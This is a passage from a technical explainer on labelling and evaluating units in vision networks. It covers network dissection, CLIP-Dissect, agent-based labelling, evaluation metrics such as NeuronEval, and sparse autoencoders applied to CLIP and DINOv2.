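The test also doesn't rule out that other directions could match concepts better than units do, because it compared units only with random alternatives. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) learned 512 directions in a ResNet-18 and dissected them as if they were units. Of these, 407 passed the 0.04 cut-off, covering 269 distinct concepts, 165 of them scenes. Sparse autoencoders also depend on the possibility that learned directions are easier to interpret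 than units.

### What changed the number of detectors

The 2017 studies compared the last convolutional layers of several networks. ResNet-152 had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than those trained on single objects, possibly because recognising a kitchen or a street involves recognising several objects.

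Deeper networks seemed easier to interpret, but the networks' last layers also differ in width. In the extended study, Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, and VGG-16 had the highest ratio. A wide layer can therefore contain more concepts in total while a smaller share of its units adds a new one.

Bau and colleagues also widened AlexNet's conv5 layer from 256 to 768 units and replaced the fully connected layers above it with average pooling. The new network had many more unique detectors and about the same accuracy. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of unique concepts. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet had reached its capacity to separate concepts, or that scene classification needs only a limited number of them. The extra units may instead have responded to things that are missing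 from Broden and therefore not counted.

The training task affected the number and type of concepts that units matched. AlexNets trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving image puzzles, developed many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour. In the extended study, a ResNet-18 trained to write captions developed many object detectors. The label-free tasks of 2017 were much simpler than the pretraining of DINOv3, so these results do not show what its units respond to.

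Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes, which would reduce the number of detectors much as the random rotation did. ResNet-152 also uses batch normalisation but had the most detectors, so networks that use it do not always have few.

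In 2017, larger networks seemed more interpretable. Deeper networks had more concept detectors, and widening a layer added more up to a point. Networks with more object detectors also tended to have features that worked better on new classification tasks. These findings concern only the number of Broden concepts detected, however, and the later human study by Zimmermann and colleagues did not find that larger networks had more understandable units.

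### Removing units

An IoU score measures how closely a unit's activation coincides with a concept, but not whether the unit affects the output. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) tested for such effects by setting units to zero in a VGG-16 that classifies photographs into 365 scene types.

They also changed the dissection procedure, replacing the human annotations with a segmentation network, which allowed 1,825 concepts, and setting the threshold to keep the top 1% of activations. The new masks were far from exact, as the segmentation network's average IoU was 23.4% for objects. In the last convolutional layer, the labels covered 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit matched airplanes with an IoU of only 0.09, although the dissected network's training data had no airplane label. The unit was still a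 fairly good detector. On ImageNet, which the dissected network had not trained on, a simple threshold on the unit separated airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

To find which units mattered for "ski resort", Bau and colleagues removed each of the layer's 512 units in turn and measured how well the network still distinguished ski resorts from other scenes. They used training images to rank the units and separate images to measure the final effects. The four most important units had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees.

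| Units removed | Ski resort against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held across all 365 scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene cut accuracy for that scene to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 cut it by only 3.6 percentage points. Units important to many scenes also tended to have higher IoU scores than those important to one or none.

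This is strong evidence that the network relies on a few units for each scene. It is weaker evidence for the labels, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by their effect on accuracy. Setting the "snow" unit to zero removes all its activations, including weaker ones that the label does not describe, and the network might be using those.

Their experiment on a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces images, tested the labels more directly. They removed the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree" from a network that generates pictures of churches, which reduced the area of trees in 10,000 generated images by 53.3%. Buildings stayed in place, and the network filled in walls that the trees had hidden. When they switched on 20 "door" units, doors appeared on buildings but almost never in the sky or on trees. The labels predicted the type of change, but nearly half the tree area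 remained, so other units must also help produce trees.

Removing any 20 units could in principle disrupt an image, so such tests need a random control, which the earlier *GAN Dissection* (2018) included. Removing 20 units that it had linked to visible defects improved an image-quality score, where lower is better, from 43.16 to 27.14, while removing 20 random units left the score at 43.17.

### Labels made of several concepts

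Network dissection gives each unit one concept from a fixed list. A unit that responds to both dogs and lamps therefore gets only one of the two labels.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended the labels to logical formulas built with AND, OR and NOT. One unit in their ResNet-18 got the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are too many possible formulas to test, so Mu and Andreas used beam search, which begins with single concepts, adds one concept at a time, and keeps only the ten best formulas at each length.

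Formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. Network dissection had labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The longer formula for that unit included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, and its IoU was 0.17. The unit apparently responds to sports fields in general, for which the concept list had no single word.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand. They judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination and that 31% were polysemantic. In some cases the formula was only a clue to what the unit detected. For example, a unit labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" seemed to detect vertical rails, which Broden does not annotate.

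A longer formula can also raise the IoU without describing the unit much better. In the earlier example, the unit and "dog" shared 300 pixels out of a union of 2,200. Suppose "lamp" covers 500 other pixels, of which only 80 lie in the unit's mask. The formula "dog OR lamp" then has an IoU of 380/2,620, or 0.145, up from 0.136. In general, if the current IoU is $I/U$ and a new concept adds $i$ shared pixels and $e$ pixels outside the unit's mask, the score rises whenever

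$$\frac{i}{e} > \frac{I}{U}.$$

Most scores are below 0.1, so even a concept that barely overlaps with the unit can improve the formula.

Beam search can also miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduced a search that always finds the best formula up to a fixed maximum length. For formulas of up to three Broden concepts, beam search returned a different formula from the exact search for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. The gains from exact search were small, with average IoU rising from 0.073 to 0.077 for the affected ResNet-18 units. The exact search took about 96 minutes per unit, compared with about two minutes for the faster beam searches.

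Some formulas tied because no image in the dataset separated them. For example, "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" and "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" fitted one unit equally well. The two formulas disagree only about a ball pit in a dining room, which no Broden image shows. A better search cannot break the tie without new images. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) reduces the dependence on human annotations by using a segmentation model to draw masks for any concepts researchers name.

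### Below the strongest activations

Formulas still described only a unit's top 0.5% of activations. In 2023, La Rosa and colleagues divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and found a formula of up to three concepts for each range. A faster beam search made this practical by reducing the time per formula from over 60 minutes to less than two.

In a ResNet-18, the lowest activation range had the highest average IoU, 0.27 compared with 0.09 for the highest range, but the least informative labels. Many were combinations of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same ones recurred across units. La Rosa and colleagues got similar labels from untrained networks, so the search returns such labels when activations are random. For this reason, they classed 93% of the lowest ranges as unspecialised. The high IoU probably reflects the larger area that weak activations cover,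 which raises the maximum possible score.

Higher activation ranges often had more specific labels. For example, one unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Other units had unrelated labels at different levels, such as one whose labels included windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of 128 units to be polysemantic across all five ranges, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found in the top range. La Rosa and colleagues warn that their judgement is subjective, and a unit with five labels also has more chances to count as polysemantic. Even so, a label based on the top 0.5% of activations can miss much of what a unit does.

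By contrast, in a DenseNet layer whose activations could be negative, the middle range (close to zero) was unspecialised for 95% of units, while the lowest and highest ranges were each unspecialised for only 5%. Strongly negative activations can therefore correspond to specific concepts, but ordinary network dissection never examines these activations.

### Dissection on vision transformers

Dissection needs a spatial map for each unit, and *CoSy* (2024) describes the original method and compositional labels as mainly applicable to convolutional units. La Rosa and Gilpin's exact search covers only CNNs.

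A ViT's patch tokens can substitute for a CNN's feature maps, as they do for Grad-CAM. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) arranged the tokens in a grid so that each entry of the token vectors formed a two-dimensional map, which dissection could score the same way as a CNN's.

The resulting labels would need more caution because attention mixes information between patches, so a high activation may not reflect what its own patch shows. For example, dissection may label a unit "sky" if the unit responds to the outlier tokens that appear on plain background in some large ViTs. Token vectors also have negative entries, so the top 0.5% of activations may omit half of the informative range, as in the DenseNet layer.

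Researchers can avoid the spatial map by comparing a unit's overall response to each image with a description of that image. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) did this for ViT units using CLIP-Dissect, which needs no masks or labelled images.

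## Labelling units automatically and checking the labels

Network dissection can only use concepts that people have outlined by hand or that a segmentation model has learned to outline. Later methods take their labels from models trained on images and text, which removes most of the human work. But each label then depends on a second network, and a user can't easily tell that network's mistakes from facts about the unit.

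### CLIP-Dissect

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on captioned images so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP to label units without annotated images. The user supplies the network to explain, a set of ordinary images and a list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English.

The method first uses CLIP to compare every image with every word. If $I_i$ is CLIP's vector for image $i$ and $T_j$ is its vector for word $j$, their similarity is $P_{ij} = I_i \cdot T_j$. A softmax over all the words turns these similarities into $p(t\mid x)$, the probability that CLIP assigns to word $t$ for image $x$. This step does not involve the network under study.

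Next, the network processes the same images. CLIP-Dissect averages each unit's feature map, which leaves one activation per image.

Finally, it looks for the word that best fits the images that activate the unit. The matching score for unit $k$ is

$$s_k(t) = \sum_x \log\big(1 + w_k(x)\,(p(t\mid x) - 1)\big) - \log p(t).$$

The weight $w_k(x)$ is 0.998 for the image that activates the unit most, falls evenly to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others. An image that clearly shows the concept adds about 0 to the sum, while one that clearly lacks it adds −6.2 if it ranks first and −3.5 if it ranks hundredth. A single odd image therefore lowers a word's score without ruling the word out. The last term estimates how well the word fits the layer's units on average. Subtracting it penalises words like "photograph" that would fit almost any unit.

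Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on final-layer units, whose correct labels are the class names. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the word list, it labelled 95% of ResNet-50's output units correctly, compared with 15.9% when plain cosine similarity was the score. On a scene classifier, it was right for 58% of the 267 units whose class names appear in Broden, the annotated collection that network dissection uses. Network dissection was right for 44%, even with those annotations. Hidden units are harder, and among 500 random ones, the description was a good match for 65.5% on average.

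Labelling the 3,904 units in five layers of ResNet-50 took 3 minutes 50 seconds on one GPU, or about 0.06 seconds per unit. Network dissection took over four hours.

CLIP-Dissect's labels are limited by what CLIP recognises, and Oikarinen and Weng warn that the method may fail on specialised material such as astronomical images. Averaging the feature map also discards location, which makes low-level patterns harder to identify. CLIP-Dissect can name things that are absent from the images. Using a set of images with no birds or dogs, it found the right species for 22 of 59 bird units and the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units. It identified a heron unit from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This ability is useful, but a user could not have confirmed the heron label by looking at those pictures.

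### Captions, combinations and vectors

MILAN, which Evan Hernandez and colleagues introduced in 2022, generates a caption for a unit's most activating images. Its model learns from captions that people wrote for the top images of many other units, so it needs human examples but no fixed list of concepts. MILAN took 55 minutes 30 seconds on the same five layers. In examples from Oikarinen and Weng, its captions were sometimes very accurate but often too generic or wrong, and a version trained only on scene networks had trouble with concepts such as spiders.

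Describe-and-Dissect, by Nicholas Bai and colleagues, uses pretrained language models to describe the top images, so it needs neither this training nor human captions. Like MILAN, however, it doesn't use the images that activate a unit weakly.

Linear explanations, which Oikarinen and Weng proposed in 2024, cover the whole range of activations. A label such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat" predicts that dogs activate the unit more strongly than cats, and that both activate it more than other things do. The weights come from fitting a linear model that predicts the unit's activation on each image from the image's concept scores. Those scores can be the dataset's class labels or the output of SigLIP, a newer CLIP-style model. Using SigLIP avoids labelling images by hand, but its recognition errors become errors in the explanation.

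In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used SigLIP to predict from a unit's label how strongly the unit should respond to each image, then correlated the predictions with the real activations. On ViT-B/16, linear explanations scored 0.30 with one concept per unit and 0.35 with an average of 1.8 concepts. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.18 and MILAN 0.02. The linear explanations probably have some advantage because SigLIP was used both to produce them and to score them.

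SemanticLens, from Maximilian Dreyer and colleagues (2025), encodes each unit's most activating images with a model such as CLIP and averages the results into one vector for the unit. A user can then type "dog" and retrieve the units whose vectors are closest to that word's vector, or compare units from two networks. People don't have to read labels one by one, and once the images are encoded, a search requires only inner products. However, errors in CLIP's image vectors carry over to the unit vectors. Averaging also gives a polysemantic unit that responds to dogs and lamps a vector somewhere between the two, which may be a poor match for either word.

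### Agents that run experiments

The methods above describe images that already exist. MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a language model that can also generate new images. If a unit's top images all show dogs on grass, the agent can generate a dog on sand and a lawn with no dog, and measure the unit's response to each. This automates the work of a researcher who forms and tests hypotheses by hand.

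In *AnyBottle* (2026), the instructions for a version of MAIA give the model functions to retrieve the images that most activate the unit, generate images from text, edit images, and measure the unit's activation. The model writes short programs that call these functions, usually with one to three prompts or edits at a time, and revises its hypothesis after each result. After 25 rounds, it receives an instruction to conclude.

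Labelling units with agents is expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues paid about $65 to label 100 ResNet-50 units with MAIA and $116 for 100 ViT units. These totals include second attempts on about 10 ResNet-50 units and 20 ViT units for which the first run produced no description. At the ViT price, labelling DINOv3's 327,680 units would cost about $380,000. The open models they tried in place of GPT-4o often failed to write working code or lost track of the images. By 2026, AnyBottle had a shortened prompt for models that run locally, which may reduce the cost.

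*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor, SAIA, which can write several blocks of code per experiment, reuse earlier results, and use newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *LINE* (2026) also generates images of candidate concepts, and a language model refines the label over several rounds.

An agent can make mistakes that are impossible with simpler methods. The image generator may draw a concept badly or add grass whenever the prompt mentions a dog, and the language model may misinterpret the results. So far, running more experiments has not produced better labels on average. In the SigLIP-based comparison, MAIA scored 0.14 on ResNet-50 and 0.15 on ViT-B/16, below CLIP-Dissect on both.

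### Activation vectors and concept vectors

Researchers have judged labels in many ways, from showing images to paid raters to simulating activations with another model. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) put most of these in a common form, called NeuronEval, in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Every evaluation compares two lists of numbers with one entry per image. The activation vector $a_k$ records how strongly unit $k$ responded, and the concept vector $c_t$ records whether label $t$ applies, according to annotators, raters or a model. The evaluation is then a function

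$$s_M(a_k, c_t),$$

where $M$ is the chosen metric. Many metrics first turn $a_k$ into ones and zeros by counting only the strongest activations as active.

One example is a unit that responds to pets, tested on six images that show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit's activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The concept vector is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) for "dog" and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) for "animal". Recall is the share of activating images to which the label applies. Precision is the share of images matching the label that activate the unit. IoU here counts images instead of pixels.

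| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" and "animal" both have perfect recall, although half the animals do not activate the unit. "Pet", "dog" and "cat" all have perfect precision, because every image that matches any of these labels activates the unit. Only IoU gives "pet", the best label, a higher score than all the others.

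The example also shows a weakness in the most common human evaluation, in which raters see a unit's top images and judge whether the label fits. This measures recall, the share of activating images that match the label. Raters never see the bear or the flamingo, so they can't discover that "animal" is too broad. Bau and colleagues used this kind of evaluation for network dissection. It is popular because raters need to judge only a few images per unit.

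### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the two failures into tests of the metrics, much as weight randomisation tests heatmap methods. They start with a concept vector that describes a unit well. The missing-labels test changes a random half of its ones to zeros, which imitates a label that is too specific. The extra-labels test changes random zeros to ones until the number of ones doubles, which imitates a label that is too general. Both changes make the description worse, so the metric's score should fall.

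They applied 18 metrics to real units and directions in vision and language models, and to simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in every test. The table shows the share of real units whose score fell.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Yes |
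| AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) | 96% | 99% | Yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | No |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | No |
| Correlation on top and random images only | 88% | 60% | No |

Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. Suppose a unit responds to 10 of 10,000 images and its label matches exactly those ten. Adding ten false matches lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5 but accuracy only from 100% to 99.9%, because the other 9,980 images are still correct. Mixing top images with random ones doesn't solve this, since the top images are so overrepresented that the resulting score resembles recall.

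Passing both tests is necessary for a reliable metric but not sufficient. IoU and F1 depend on the threshold the evaluator sets for counting a unit as active, which also limits network dissection's scores for common concepts. With a high threshold, a single breed could outscore "dog" for a unit that responds to all dogs, if that breed produced the strongest activations. The weakness of cosine similarity is that it changes when every activation rises by the same amount.

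Correlation has neither problem. It also did best in a second comparison, where Oikarinen and colleagues used units with known concepts to measure how consistently each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation scored 0.88 out of 1, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, IoU and F1 0.81, and recall 0.67. Most of these units came from final layers, and hidden units may behave differently.

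### Evaluation with generated images

It is hard to find natural photographs for every possible label. *CoSy* therefore gives the label to an image generator, runs the generated images and a control set of real photographs through the network, and compares the unit's activations. Its first score, the AUC, is

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{a\in A_0}\sum_{b\in A_1}\mathbf{1}[a<b],$$

where $A_0$ contains the activations for the $n$ control images and $A_1$ those for the $m$ generated ones. It is the proportion of pairs in which the generated image activates the unit more, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing. The second score, the mean activation difference (MAD), subtracts the average control activation from the average generated one and divides by the standard deviation of the controls.

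Networks might respond unnaturally to generated images, so the researchers first tested output units with known classes. Generated images activated these units slightly more than real photographs of the same class did. Correct labels had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 on four networks, and random labels 0.44 to 0.49.

The benchmark then compared MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, which chooses among the dataset's own labels by AUC. On ViT-B/16, MILAN averaged 0.53, CLIP-Dissect 0.78 and INVERT 0.89. On a small self-supervised ViT, CLIP-Dissect led with 0.95, against 0.73 for INVERT and 0.59 for MILAN. INVERT has an advantage in this comparison because the test also uses AUC. MILAN's captions included "white areas" and "similar patterns", which an image generator can hardly draw, so part of its low score may be due to the generator. Scores also fall in lower layers, where units respond to patterns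 that are hard to put into words, but the same problem makes this result difficult to interpret.

Both CoSy scores fail the missing-labels test because the evaluation never checks whether photographs outside the label also activate the unit. For the unit that responds to pets, generated images of dogs would activate it about as strongly as a mixture of generated images of dogs and cats, so "dog" and "pet" would get nearly the same score. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) measures the share of generated images that activate a unit significantly. This measure is a form of precision and has the same bias towards narrow labels.

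Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision with generated images and recall with human ratings of top images, then combining the two into an F1 score. This score penalises labels that are too narrow or too broad.

### Cheaper human judgements

Correlation is a better metric than recall, but it requires knowing, for every image, whether the label applies. At 0.4 cents per judgement, three raters for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would cost 600 dollars for one label. A small random sample is not enough. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, there is a 91% chance that 90 random images will contain no example of it.

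The crowdsourcing study by Oikarinen and colleagues reduces the cost in two ways. The first is importance sampling, which chooses images that are likely to affect the result. SigLIP estimates how well the label fits each image, and the probability of showing image $x$ to raters is roughly proportional to

$$|\bar a_k(x)\,\bar c_t(x)|,$$

where $\bar a_k$ is the unit's activation and $\bar c_t$ is SigLIP's estimate, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Each sampled image then gets a weight that corrects for how likely it was to be chosen. Errors in SigLIP make the sampling less efficient but should not bias the result. This required about 30 times fewer images than random sampling for the same accuracy.

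The second change is in how the study combines votes. Raters made mistakes on 13% of images, so for a rare concept most "yes" votes are false. Bayes' rule takes this into account. Suppose the concept has a 1% chance of being in an image and two raters say that it is there. The probability that they are right is

$$\frac{0.87^2 \times 0.01}{0.87^2\times 0.01 + 0.13^2\times 0.99} \approx 0.31,$$

whereas a majority vote would treat the concept as present. With SigLIP's estimate for each image in place of the fixed 1%, the method needed about five times fewer ratings.

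Together, the two changes lowered the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720. The study covered five labelling methods and 100 units in each of two networks. For each label, two raters rated each of 90 images. The table shows the average correlation between label and activation.

| Method | ResNet-50, fixed 1% | ViT-B/16, fixed 1% | ResNet-50, SigLIP estimate | ViT-B/16, SigLIP estimate |
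|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanation, one concept | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| INVERT, one concept | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Linear explanations came first in every column, and Oikarinen and colleagues describe their lead as clear. The evidence is weaker in the two columns with a fixed 1%, where SigLIP does not help decide what is in the images. There, the lead over the runner-up is only slightly more than one standard error of the difference, if the averages are treated as independent. The other columns partly rely on SigLIP, which also produced the winning labels.

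The low scores matter more than the ranking. A correlation of 0.2 means a label accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. Rater errors probably lower the scores somewhat, and one concept cannot describe a polysemantic unit, but a typical label still leaves most of the unit's behaviour unexplained. The study suggests that MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect did poorly because they focus on top images, which makes their labels too specific, and because their quality varies from unit to unit. It also acknowledges that language-model methods may do better on SAE features, which tend to have a single meaning.

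### Statistical guarantees

A good score may also be a matter of luck. Besides their limit on the error of a measured IoU, Yan and colleagues derived similar limits for other metrics. For the AUC, with $n$ images, $m$ candidate concepts and a concept that appears in a share $\rho$ of the images, the measured value is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2m/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}}$$

of the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 50,000 images, 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.03 for a concept in one image out of ten. For a concept in one image out of 1,000, it is 0.33, which is too wide to be useful when guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect label scores 1.

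In simulations, estimates of accuracy converged to the true value fastest, even for rare concepts. But accuracy fails both NeuronEval tests, so a metric can be easy to estimate precisely and still be a poor measure of whether a label is right.

Yan and colleagues also propose giving each unit a set of labels instead of a single one. Their method, Bootstrap Explanation, resamples the original image set 100 times with replacement and labels the unit on each sample. It then collects the most frequent labels until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. If a unit is labelled "dog" in 96 runs, its set contains only "dog", while a unit whose labels vary more gets a larger set. On ResNet-50, network dissection gave more stable and concrete labels than CLIP-Dissect, whose labels included "fostering" and "bibliographic".

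The set is guaranteed to contain the right concept only if that concept is among the candidates and its true score exceeds every other candidate's by a fixed margin. Neither condition holds for a unit that responds to something nobody has named. A label can also be stable but wrong, because if CLIP consistently mistakes one material for another, all 100 runs may repeat the mistake.

### Predicting activation but not effect

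All these evaluations test whether a label predicts when a unit is active. Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish this from the unit's effect on the output, which NeuronEval does not cover. A unit that responds only to snow, and is labelled "snow", might have no effect on later layers, or it might lower the network's score for "beach". Generating more images of snow cannot show which is true, because the output depends on how later layers combine this unit with all the others.

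Labels contain some information about units' effects, at least near the output. In ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng compared CLIP-Dissect's labels for units in the second-to-last layer with the names of the classes those units connect to. Labels and class names tended to be more similar where the connecting weight was higher, but the correlation was only 0.12 over all two million weights and 0.26 over the 50,000 largest. For most connections, the label is therefore a weak predictor of how much a unit contributes to a class.

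Testing the unit's effect requires changing its activation while keeping the rest of the layer the same, as Bau and colleagues did with the "tree" units of an image generator. In an equivalent test on a classifier, researchers would predict which class scores should change, and by how much, before removing the "snow" unit, then compare the result with that of removing random units.

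## Sparse autoencoders: replacing units with learned features

Labels explain so little of a typical unit's behaviour partly because many units are polysemantic. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then interpret those entries, called SAE features, instead of the units.

### Superposition

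The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more concepts than it has units. Each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and the layer's activation vector is a sum of the directions of whatever concepts are present. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j, \qquad m \gg n,$$

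where $x$ contains the activations of $n$ units, $f_j$ is the direction of concept $j$, and $a_j$ is the strength of the concept, which is zero for most concepts at any one time.

Suppose a layer has two units and must represent three concepts. It can spread their directions evenly around a circle:

$$f_{\text{dog}} = (1,\,0), \quad f_{\text{lamp}} = (-0.5,\,0.87), \quad f_{\text{grass}} = (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

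The first unit has an activation of 1 for a dog and −0.5 for a lamp or grass. The second doesn't respond to dogs, but its activation rises for lamps and falls for grass. An activation of 0.5 in the first unit could mean a faint dog, or a clear dog next to a lamp. Choosing different axes doesn't help. A unit responds to dogs alone only if its axis is at right angles to both the lamp and grass directions. In two dimensions, that would require those directions to lie on the same line, and they don't.

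The concepts can still be recovered if few of them occur together. We can recover them by taking the inner product of $x$ with each of the three directions and setting negative results to zero. A dog alone then gives (1, 0, 0), and a lamp alone gives (0, 1, 0). A dog with a lamp gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), which identifies the right concepts at half their strength. If all three concepts are present, their directions cancel out and none of them can be recovered.

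### How a Top-k SAE works

An SAE learns such directions from examples. Researchers run many images through a frozen network, collect the activation vectors from one layer, and train the SAE to reproduce them. For a vector $x$, the Top-k version computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_d z + b_d,$$

in the notation of Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*. The encoder $W_e$ gives every feature an activation. The TopK step keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder $W_d$ has one column per feature, which is that feature's direction, and adds up the columns of the active features in proportion to their activations. Training minimises the reconstruction loss $\|x-\hat x\|_2^2$ and needs no labels.

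A patch token in ViT-Base has 768 entries. Expanding it tenfold gives 7,680 features, and the encoder and decoder have about 5.9 million weights each. With $k = 38$, about 0.5% of the features are active for each patch. The limit applies to each patch separately, so an image with 196 patches can have up to 7,448 non-zero entries, spread over many features.

Other versions enforce sparsity differently. The earliest SAEs penalized the sum of the activations, which also shrinks the ones worth keeping. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch, so a complicated image can use more features than a plain one. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries, in which the first group of features must reconstruct the input without the others.

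### Features in CLIP and DINOv2

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained an SAE with 16,000 features on DINOv2. One feature was active on the shadows of dogs, another on barbers but not their clients, and a third on the edges of petals. These examples were selected, so they don't show how clear a typical feature is.

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced a measure for that purpose, the MonoSemanticity score. It is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the feature:

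$$\mathrm{MS}^k = \frac{\sum_{n\neq m} \tilde a^k_n\,\tilde a^k_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a^k_n\,\tilde a^k_m}.$$

Here $\tilde a^k_n$ is the activation of feature $k$ on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of the two images' vectors in another network, usually DINOv2. (The published equation divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. Sparse features could not then score close to 1, as many do, so the version above is probably the one that Pach and colleagues computed.)

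For example, in a set of four images, the first two show dogs, the third a lamp and the fourth a sky. The two dog images have a similarity of 0.8, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.1. A feature with activations (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.8. A unit with activations (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0) scores (0.4 + 0.05 + 0.025)/1.25 = 0.38.

In each of five layers of a CLIP ViT-L, the best raw unit scored 0.01, while the best SAE feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer, the type of SAE and the size of its dictionary. The gain doesn't come only from bigger dictionaries having more chances to contain one excellent feature. Even with as many features as the layer had units, about 90% of SAE features scored higher than the raw units. Pach and colleagues also showed people the top 16 images for pairs of features and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. Over 1,000 questions, the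 majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time, and 93.5% of the time for the pairs whose scores differed most.

The comparison with raw units probably exaggerates the improvement. A raw unit is partly active on almost every image, so its score is close to the average similarity of two random photographs, even if the images that activate it most strongly all show dogs. An SAE feature is zero on most images, so pairs that include those images drop out of the average. The score also favours features for whole objects. A feature that responded only to the colour red would have a single meaning but a low score, because the DINOv2 embeddings of red cars and red apples are not very similar.

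### Steering a multimodal model

Pach and colleagues also tested whether features affect a model's output. They inserted an SAE between the CLIP encoder and the language model of LLaVA, which answers questions about images. To steer LLaVA, they set one feature to a chosen value in every image token, decoded the result, and passed it to the unchanged language model.

Gradually raising a "pencil" feature made LLaVA write more and more about pencils when it was given a white image and asked for a love poem. When LLaVA was given a photograph of knives and strawberries on a board, gradually lowering the "knife" feature below zero made it first describe the knives as wooden utensils and then leave them out. It still mentioned the strawberries.

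In a larger test, LLaVA described an image in one word while one feature at a time was set to 100. The test measured the CLIP similarity between that word and the feature's top images. With a white image and 1,000 features, steering raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. This increase is about half the gap between the averages for random pairs of images and class names (0.185) and correct pairs (0.283).

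This is causal evidence that the language model responds to the feature's direction, but LLaVA may not rely on that direction in ordinary use. A control with random directions of the same strength would show how much of the effect is specific to SAE features. *SALVE* (2025) instead uses SAE features to guide permanent edits to the weights of a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/16.

### Reconstruction error and dead features

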